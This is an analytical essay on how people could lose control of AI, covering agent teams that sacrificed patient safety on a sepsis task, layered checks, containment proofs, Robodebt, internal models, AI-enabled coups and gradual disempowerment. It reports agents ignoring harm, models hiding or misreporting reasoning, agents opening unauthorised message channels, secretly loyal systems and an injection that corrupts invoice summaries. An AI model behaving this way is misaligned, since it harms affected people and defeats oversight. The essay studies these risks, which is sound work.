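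The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would pay for treating only 14. The agents had to decide which goal to give up, and teams were more willing to give up safety.

| Model | Gap on sepsis task (percentage points) | Gap on news task (percentage points) |
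|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The gap is how far the team's average safety score fell below the single agent's. On the sepsis task, the score was the share of cases caught. The news task was to recommend articles when the most popular ones were mostly misinformation, and the score was the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a developer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on different work.

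Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer had one module to write, and teams less often ran the finished software on real data. When an agent did notice that patients would die, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Whether the agents in a run tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker on the news task.

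Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams' results back into the range of single agents' results. On the news task, it did the same for every model except Opus 4.6, where it closed only part of the gap between teams and single agents. The document on its own hardly changed how often agents tested the software, so it probably worked by making them more cautious.

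This remedy conflicts with least privilege, since the safety lead needs access to everyone's work. Giving one agent broad access is probably better than having no agent that can fix the combined work. But agents can also take too much initiative, as the 1,200 agents at OpenAI did when they found one another, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible. They tested only Claude models, and their software tasks set goals that could not all be met, so the results mainly concern how teams make trade-offs under pressure.

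### Why extra layers may disappoint

Suppose the company now lets its invoice agent mark invoices as ready to pay. It adds a software filter, a second AI model and a clerk, each of which misses 10% of false invoices. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of false invoices will get past all three. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe the same multiplication for redundant parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and stress that it requires independence. If the three checks all miss the same invoices, 10% will get through, the same as with one check.

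Most real cases lie in between. The next table assumes that some share of each check's misses comes from a cause that defeats every check at once, and that the rest are independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Get past three checks | Get past four checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| Half | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

Even if only a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the failure rate is more than ten times what it would be if the three checks failed independently. Adding a fourth check would then hardly help, but removing the common cause would prevent over 90% of the failures.

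These figures are averages over ordinary invoices. An agent or a fraudster who can keep trying is more likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and someone who learns from each failure will need fewer attempts.

### Finding the shared cause

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, is a method for looking for such causes before an accident. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it for industries where failures can kill. It treats an accident as a failure of control, so the analyst asks how each decision could go wrong as well as which part might break. For the invoice agent, the analysis might run as follows.

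1. Name the losses and the hazards, which are states that can lead to a loss. Here the loss is that the company pays a fraudster, and the hazard is that a false invoice has approval.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can act on what and what information comes back. The agent reads each invoice and writes a summary. The filter, the second model and the clerk all read the summary.
3. List the unsafe control actions. For example, the clerk might approve a false invoice, or find the error only after the payment has gone out.
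4. Work out what could lead to each one. The clerk approves a false invoice because the summary describes it as genuine, and the filter and the second model pass it for the same reason.

Text hidden in an invoice could therefore defeat all three checks by corrupting the summary. Each check would still work as designed, so testing them one at a time might not reveal the problem. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix, because the clerk and the filter can read the original invoice and order instead of the summary.

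STPA depends on the analyst's imagination and doesn't estimate how likely a failure is. The version Barrett and colleagues worked out covers a simple system with one controller. They leave teams of agents and self-modifying systems to later work, and regard the use of STPA for superhuman AI as an open question.

### Could one program check all the others?

Hazard analysis can miss things, and Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016; journal version 2021) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that a perfect check for harm is impossible. Their argument builds on the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The paper shows that a perfect harm checker could solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

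1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and its input, and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Pick any program T and input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs for ever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore settle whether T stops.
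5. No program can settle this for every T and I, so the checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and conclude that nobody could contain it. Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general test can tell which programs have it. This means that no general test could even tell which programs are superintelligent.

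The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, points out in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. It shows that no single method works for every program, but a particular program may still be possible to check. For example, a program that prints the date and stops is plainly harmless, and anyone can prove that it stops.

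Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the "busy beaver", illustrates this. Among very simple programs of a given size, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most marks before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 about 40 programs of one small size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every case of that size, using some methods that handled whole groups of programs and separate proofs for the hardest ones.

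A checker can also err on the side of caution. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control strategy to stop harmful programs and allow all others. The contradiction disappears if a checker may also stop programs it can't decide about. The simplest such checker blocks every program, which is safe but useless, so the practical question is how much useful work a cautious checker would allow.

Alfonseca and colleagues expect that engineers can guarantee very little. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think that a machine able to help with epidemics or poverty would be too unrestricted to verify. However, engineers can verify just a small gate that the machine's actions must pass through. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires.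 Later proofs showed that seL4 can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. These proofs hold however clever the programs are, provided that the hardware works as the researchers assumed.

The theorem also applies to ordinary software, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that nobody can prove a phone app won't set off a nuclear war. People use phones anyway because they have other reasons to think this won't happen. The theorem can't show whether they would have similar reasons to think a superintelligent machine won't cause a catastrophe.

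### What would a guarantee need?

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to provide the kind of assurance that regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. They doubt that testing alone can provide it. OpenAI had people test ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing takes a long time to rule out rare failures. A car that fails on average once in a million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. It would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. Even then, the rate could change if other drivers behaved differently around such cars.

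An approach called guaranteed-safe AI would need a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

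For a warehouse robot, this is fairly easy. The world model might be that the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second, and that people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. The specification is that the robot must never touch a person while it is moving. The robot needs 2.5 seconds and 3 metres to stop, and in that time a person can walk 3.75 metres towards it. A rule that makes the robot brake whenever anyone comes within 7 metres therefore meets the specification. The proof works for any AI system that plans the robot's route, as long as the rule can override that system.

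But the guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If a wet floor halves the braking, the safe distance is nearly 12 metres and the 7-metre rule fails. The proof also doesn't cover a person who runs, or one whom the sensors miss. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a world model that covers every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, errs on the side of caution.

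This is much harder for a general-purpose agent. A world model for an agent that writes emails would have to predict how people will respond. The specification would need a mathematical definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that existing definitions are mostly theoretical. A verifier also can't decide how much risk to accept, a decision they would ideally have society make collectively.

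Developers could try to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites early work in which researchers measured how far a simplified model departs from the system it represents. Developers can account for that difference in the guarantee. If the proof allows a 0.1% chance of failure in the simplified model, and the simplification could add up to 2 percentage points, the guarantee for the real system should allow for a 2.1% chance of failure.

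*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that a model that predicts well on average may still be unsafe to rely on. Errors can enter through the system's observations, its memory, its predictions or how it carries out its plans, and later updates can make them permanent. A planner makes this worse because it searches for actions that look good according to the model, and some will look good only because the model is wrong about them.

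Guarantees will therefore probably come first for the parts of a system that interact only with other software. Engineers could prove that the invoice agent's program has no way to send data over the network, because they know the rules of the computer it runs on. Proving that its drafts will never mislead a clerk would require a model of how the clerk interprets them.

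## How can society lose control that the makers keep?

A proof that a system meets its specification protects only the people whose interests the specification covers. If a company or a ministry writes the specification alone, the system can do exactly what its owner wants while the people it affects have no say in its goals and no way to correct its mistakes.

### Putting society in the loop

*Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) starts from the human in the loop, who can catch a system's errors and take responsibility for them. This is enough when everyone wants the same thing, as when a pilot monitors an autopilot and all the passengers want to land safely. But people disagree about what software should do when it steers millions of cars or picks the news for a whole country. Rahwan argues that such systems need both human oversight and a social contract, which is an agreement on whose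 values count, how to settle trade-offs and how to check that the system complies.

Suppose a carmaker can choose between two settings for its driverless cars. Under the first, 10 passengers and 50 pedestrians die each year. Under the second, 20 passengers and 25 pedestrians die. In total, 15 fewer people die each year under the second, but passengers buy the cars, so the maker has a reason to prefer the first. If it chose the first, an engineer who watched every car would find nothing to correct, because the cars would be doing what the maker intended.

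Surveys can help people reach agreement. One by Rahwan and others, on dilemmas for driverless cars, had collected over 30 million decisions by 2017. Another method is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. If they wanted to make the worst case as mild as possible, and the two groups were the same size, they would choose the second setting.

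Rahwan would have auditors check compliance by studying how a system behaves, since a learning system's source code reveals little about its behaviour. For example, they could test a car in simulated traffic. But the car might detect the simulation, as Volkswagen's diesel software detected emissions tests, so someone also has to monitor it on real roads.

The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in the 1920s that the public can't weigh technical policies, because nobody can be well informed about all of them. Rahwan largely agrees but replies that experts can't decide what a society should value. Leaving technical questions to experts and values to the public is sensible, but it assumes that whoever runs the system will listen to the public.

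### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to look for benefit overpayments. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains the method, income averaging. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period under review, and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

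Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The person therefore seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates an overpayment of A$6,500, although the person owes nothing.

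The government raised debts against people who could not explain the difference, and could take the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

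The government never lost control of this system. It had chosen the rule that the software applied, and officials could switch the software off. Information Age reports that full automation was meant to produce as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually made in a year.

The people who received the demands had much less control. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debts. This made it hard for recipients to see what to challenge. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) objects that the government also reversed the burden of proof by making people disprove debts that it should have had to prove.

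Those who did appeal to a tribunal could win, but the ruling applied only to their own case. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the system, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. An appeal by the department would have made them public, according to The Canberra Times. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* quotes a minister in a later government, who cited at least 424 tribunal cases about averaging.

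| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging may not fit the law |
| March 2015 | A proposal for Cabinet states that no new law is needed and does not mention averaging |
| July 2015 | The scheme begins |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, gives the first of five rulings that the debts are unlawful |
| November 2019 | Claimants start a class action, and the government stops using averaging |
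| June 2021 | A court approves a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds |
| July 2023 | A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reports |
| June 2026 | A court approves a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million |

The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government then chose to "double down". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and 929,000 afterwards, so roughly four-fifths took place after the problems had become apparent. The response comes from political opponents of the ministers responsible, but these figures come from evidence given to the inquiry.

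Even a court did not have all the evidence. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. The government settled that claim before trial. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individually assessed claims are expected to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began. Money can't repair all of the harm. The 2026 judgment refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

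Even if this was a failure of government, automation allowed a bad rule to reach hundreds of thousands of people without anyone looking at their circumstances. The arithmetic was simple enough to do on paper, but then each case would have needed an official, who might have noticed that the person had been out of work for half the year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people a clear route to a review and a plain explanation of how automated decisions work. It also wanted independent experts to be able to examine the algorithms, a public body to audit them, and the tribunal to publish its important first-level rulings. These measures would provide much of the checking that Rahwan's social contract requires. But they would not force a minister to act on the results, and Commissioner Catherine Holmes warned that preventing a repeat would depend on "the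 will of the government of the day".

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy depends on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

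Society is becoming dependent on AI while it is still discovering the harms. In *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) cite a Microsoft estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population uses AI. They add that OpenAI took about two months to notice its agents' unauthorised message channels, so the public could hardly have known to object.

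Society can sometimes escape Collingridge's dilemma. Torreggiani and colleagues recall that steam-age industrialists called safety rules obsolete because technology was moving so fast, and that boilers were still exploding frequently in the early 1900s. But governments and engineers eventually imposed strict standards, long after industry had come to depend on boilers.

Sometimes people inside an organisation know or suspect early that something is wrong. Juries did not reach landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube until 2026, but court documents indicate that social media companies had already known about harm to young people. Australian government lawyers had doubts about income averaging before Robodebt began. In both cases, this information would have helped the public to act earlier.

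Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to reverse, which he called "corrigible" decades before AI researchers used the word for machines. For instance, a benefits agency could keep enough trained staff to assess claims by hand, so that payments would continue if it switched off a faulty program. The agency would have to pay for this backup every year, though it may never need it.

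### Models the public never sees

Internal deployment, a company's use of an AI system in its own work, can hide what AI is able to do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research argued that the most advanced systems would appear first inside the companies that made them. A company could use such a system to speed up its own AI research, then use the improved system to go faster still. Outsiders might not learn how far ahead the company was, or whether it still controlled the system. Stix and colleagues warned that a system could escape its makers, and that a company could quietly gain enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

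Part of this has since happened. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and generating data, and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described the model in its risk report, so it was not a complete secret. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models without intending to release them.

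By November, the gap between private and public models seemed much larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had far more powerful models than the public could use, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some people thought companies should stop training new ones.

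The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But some of what they described can be seen from outside the companies. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased OpenAI model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

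The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's point, since its victims were outside the company even though the main model was not for sale. Holding a model back stops criminals from buying access to it, but it also leaves the public to form opinions from older models. If people see each model six months late, then at the pace METR estimates, the models they see can handle tasks only about a third as long as the newest ones can. Companies can keep the public better informed without releasing a model by telling outsiders what their internal models can do, and some laws now require a degree of disclosure.

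### Power without cooperation

Robodebt needed the cooperation of ministers, lawyers and officials, many of whom could have objected more loudly. A leader who could replace such people with AI would not have to worry about their objections. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this idea in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), arguing that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy.

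Even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders and civil servants to run the state, and their refusal can end a coup. In Moscow in August 1991, an attempt to remove Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI that surpassed the best human experts at planning, weapons development and hacking could take over much of the work of soldiers and civil servants, and it would refuse orders only if someone had trained it to.

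Forethought identifies three ways AI could help a few people stage a coup. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the institution. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, so that it appears to serve everyone until the coup begins. Or a few people could have sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. The people most likely to attempt a coup are therefore heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. In all three cases the AI obeys the people attempting the coup, so solving the technical problem of obedience would make such a coup easier.

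The weakest step in the argument is the inference that plotters would no longer need people once AI could do people's work. Software can write a battle plan, but it can't occupy a parliament building, and it depends on data centres and power stations that human engineers still run. The plotters' opponents would also have AI, unless the plotters' lead was very large. Forethought's claim is about systems more capable than today's, and nobody has tested it.

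Plotters would not have to replace everyone, however. A president who already commands an army needs to replace only those who would refuse an illegal order, and armies are automating for other reasons. The danger could grow well before AI could run a country. Plotters would also be at risk themselves, because they would have to trust their AI systems with few people left to monitor those systems.

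*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the most capable systems. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Sharing access conflicts with keeping dangerous models inside one company. A possible compromise is to give access to courts, legislators and outside auditors but not to the general public, though each additional user is another opportunity for theft.

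### What the public wants, and how fast it can act

Polls suggest that many people already feel they lack control. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, one in ten was more excited than concerned, and about six in ten wanted more control over how AI affected their own lives. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

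Gallup's question mentioned the trade-off, though people can easily support slower progress in a poll because it doesn't ask them to give up a product they use. Some of the people building AI agree with the public. Mills quotes the head of alignment at Anthropic, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An Anthropic researcher who resigned that month told Fortune (2026) that companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

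Elections are slow compared with AI progress. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years. At the current rate reported by METR, the length of task that AI agents can finish would grow about a hundredfold in that time. Even at a much slower rate, legislators would be voting on systems that had changed greatly since their campaigns.

### Don't markets, courts and elections already steer technology?

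A common reply is that society has never needed a special contract for each new machine, because customers can refuse to buy it, victims can sue, and voters can elect people who will regulate it.

Markets work best for customers who have alternatives. Nobody on Australian benefits could switch to another welfare department, and a pedestrian has no contract with the maker of a driverless car. Competition can also undermine a company that shows restraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how Anthropic held out against the Pentagon on safety grounds. The Pentagon cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

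Courts have a better record. In 2021, the judge in the Robodebt case thought it showed class actions working, because about 394,000 people, many of them poor or vulnerable, could recover compensation. But the case began more than four years after the scheme did. Courts usually need a victim who knows about the harm and can trace it to someone, which would be difficult if the harm came from a model the public had never heard of.

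The US elections of 3 November 2026 were a good test of voting, because many places voted directly on data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict construction. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost 40 of them. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts 13 states and reports that several measures in Ohio passed with more than 70% of the vote. Political groups with money from AI investors and executives spent millions on races around the country, with little effect.

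This is strong evidence that voters can defeat a rich industry on a question put to them directly. Some Ohio towns acted before anyone had proposed a data centre there, because they had seen what happened to their neighbours. That is one way around Collingridge's dilemma, because when a technology spreads from place to place, people in the later places can see its effects before it reaches them.

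But the votes were about data centre construction. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concerns about electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution. A town that bans data centres controls the use of its land but gains no say over what a company trains its models to do, and the company can build elsewhere. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents are well organised, so we can't infer from the results what the whole country would have chosen.

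Wider restrictions could have more influence on AI itself, because companies need electricity and computers to train models. Ruddock notes that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses in data centre construction. If enough large states paused construction, they could slow the whole industry. But a shortage of data centres would also hold back medical research and safety testing, and companies would decide which projects got the remaining computers.

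## Can people lose control without any system resisting them?

People can lose control without any AI system disobeying them. Institutions tend to listen to people they depend on. A town can refuse a data centre because the company needs its land, and workers can strike because an employer needs their labour. In passive loss of control, people hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI systems that institutions no longer depend on people, who can't take the decisions back when they want to.

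*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the best-known version of this argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but that this depends on people influencing them. People do this deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also do it unintentionally, because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken.

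Workers have received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. If AI replaces most of this labour, firms will have less reason to produce what former workers need. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, workers moved to other tasks, but AI might take over those other tasks as well.

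In culture, harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI systems remove this limit because they can write, recommend and pass on material themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

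States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. This comparison is their best historical evidence, but it is mixed. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. This suggests that a state's need for taxpayers is one of several things that support democracy.

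Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressure can spread from one system to another, so the systems may not correct each other. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy in one system can also move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people who have lost their wages, those people can still buy things, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them.

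Loss of control might not look like a disaster, because people could grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs such as food and land.

### One firm that keeps its reviewers

The argument uses competition to explain why people would keep delegating after they saw the danger. Suppose a firm assesses 500,000 insurance claims a year and charges $12 for each. An AI assessment costs $2, and a person's review of it costs $8. The firm employs about 50 reviewers, makes a profit of $1 million a year and keeps $3 million in reserve.

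Its rivals stop reviewing. They pay about $1 per claim to fix mistakes that reviewers would have caught, so their cost is $3, and they cut their price to $9. Other mistakes cost them nothing because the claimants never appeal. The firm can't get its customers to pay extra for review, so it eventually stops reviewing too. Further competition then brings the price down to $4.

| | Price per claim | Yearly profit with review | Yearly profit without review |
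|---|---|---|---|
| Before rivals drop review | $12 | $1 million | Not tried |
| Soon after | $9 | –$0.5 million | $3 million |
| Five years later | $4 | –$3 million | $0.5 million |

Soon after dropping review, the firm can still bring it back. Its former reviewers work in other departments, and its reserve would cover the losses for six years, which might be long enough to win customers who want careful assessments. Five years later, the reviewers have left and nobody in the industry trains new ones. If training takes two years, the firm must pay about $4 million a year in wages before anyone can review a claim, and its reserve would last about ten months.

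The firm can't reverse the decision alone once rebuilding what it gave up would take longer than its money would last. Nothing newsworthy happens when it passes this point. The AI system would accept human review at any time, and anyone could switch it off, but if they did, the claims would go unassessed.

The industry as a whole could restore review more easily than a single firm could. A rule requiring every firm to do so would remove the price disadvantage, and the cost of about $7 more per claim might be acceptable. But the rule would take two years to have any effect, because there would be no trained reviewers to hire. Foreign firms not bound by the rule could also undercut those that obeyed it.

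Loss of this kind can be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that combine people and AI, finds two patterns. If mixed teams work best, firms gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. If mixing the two works worse than using only one, firms keep their people until all-AI production becomes cheaper, and then the whole industry switches. In the model, better coordination among AI systems can move an industry from the first pattern to the second. Under the second pattern, a steady number of human jobs would be poor evidence that people were secure.

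### An older worry about technology

The political theorist Langdon Winner examined fears of losing control over technology in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), though he did not think that machines had wills of their own. People build large technical systems to serve their goals, then adjust the goals to suit the systems, which Winner called "reverse adaptation". For example, an insurer might buy software to assess its policies, then stop selling policies that the software cannot assess.

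Winner also described a drift in which each choice is deliberate but nobody chooses the overall result. One proposed remedy was to disconnect a technology to see what people had come to depend on. Winner treated this as a way to learn about the technology and did not recommend smashing it.

People already depend on electricity so heavily that many would die if it were switched off. But engineers understand the grid, and its owners need those engineers to cooperate. Dependence on AI could go further, because AI can also replace the people who would notice a problem, work out an alternative and refuse to carry on. A society that relied on AI for engineering, policy advice and news might also need AI to judge whether it had become too dependent.

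In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that this account makes the mistake of technological determinism, treating technology as developing by its own logic while society merely adapts. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse and few that would slow it. But workers have resisted new technology, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12 and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the EU's labour protections and China's party control to lead to different outcomes from those in the United States, so a uniform worldwide loss of control is unlikely.

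The recent votes against data centres support Jedlička's argument, since people organised long before AI had taken most of their jobs. The textile workers are a less encouraging precedent, because the looms stayed in use. Resistance also works best while workers are still needed. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen surveillance and policing, which would make later protests easier to suppress.

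### Handing over AI research

AI companies are now delegating the work of building AI, so their research is a good place to look for passive loss of control. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that AI completed 91.3% of the company's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of merge requests (batches of changes submitted for the main code) went through with fewer than three turns of human instruction.

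The 88% figure therefore counts how often people took part, which is an imperfect measure of control. Someone can type "carry on" three times and contribute very little, while a person who writes one precise instruction and checks the result carefully may have full control even though the change counts as autonomous. The figure is still good evidence that DeepMind has not handed over the work completely.

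In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means that AI systems help people design, train and debug their successors. This is compatible with the 88%, since a system can contribute a lot to work that people direct.

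The share of work done by humans is shrinking quickly, at least in writing code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of new code across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the results. Boonstra (2026), a Google software engineer, says the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

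Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured a similar bottleneck in the wider software industry. AI greatly increased the amount of code people wrote, but much less of the gain reached released software. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If the two count equally, a standard formula for output is

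output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Increasing A tenfold while H stays at 1 raises output by only about 26%. If AI could also do the human part, so that both rose to 10, output would rise tenfold.

The human step therefore protects people's control, but it is also the most profitable step to remove. How long it lasts depends on whether AI can learn to do it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further, though METR's estimates were very uncertain.

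### Signs of lost skill and reliance

People may forget how to do a job once they stop doing it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a 21% fall in the rate at which endoscopists found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI after using it for 12 weeks. The original 2025 study covered four Polish clinics. Doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

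This is some of the best evidence of lost skill because it comes from real patients and experienced doctors. But the study was not a randomised trial, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. It also does not show whether the loss is permanent or whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with practice.

*The enrichment paradox* models mathematically when lost skill might not return. It assumes that learning requires practice and some existing skill, and that people forget what they don't use. If a tool is only moderately capable, people keep practising and stay competent. Above a threshold, they delegate so much that their skill collapses, leaving them too little to relearn from. The threshold is an AI capability of about 0.85 on the model's own scale. This number doesn't forecast what will happen in any real job, but the model explains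 how a small improvement in a tool could cause a large and lasting loss of skill.

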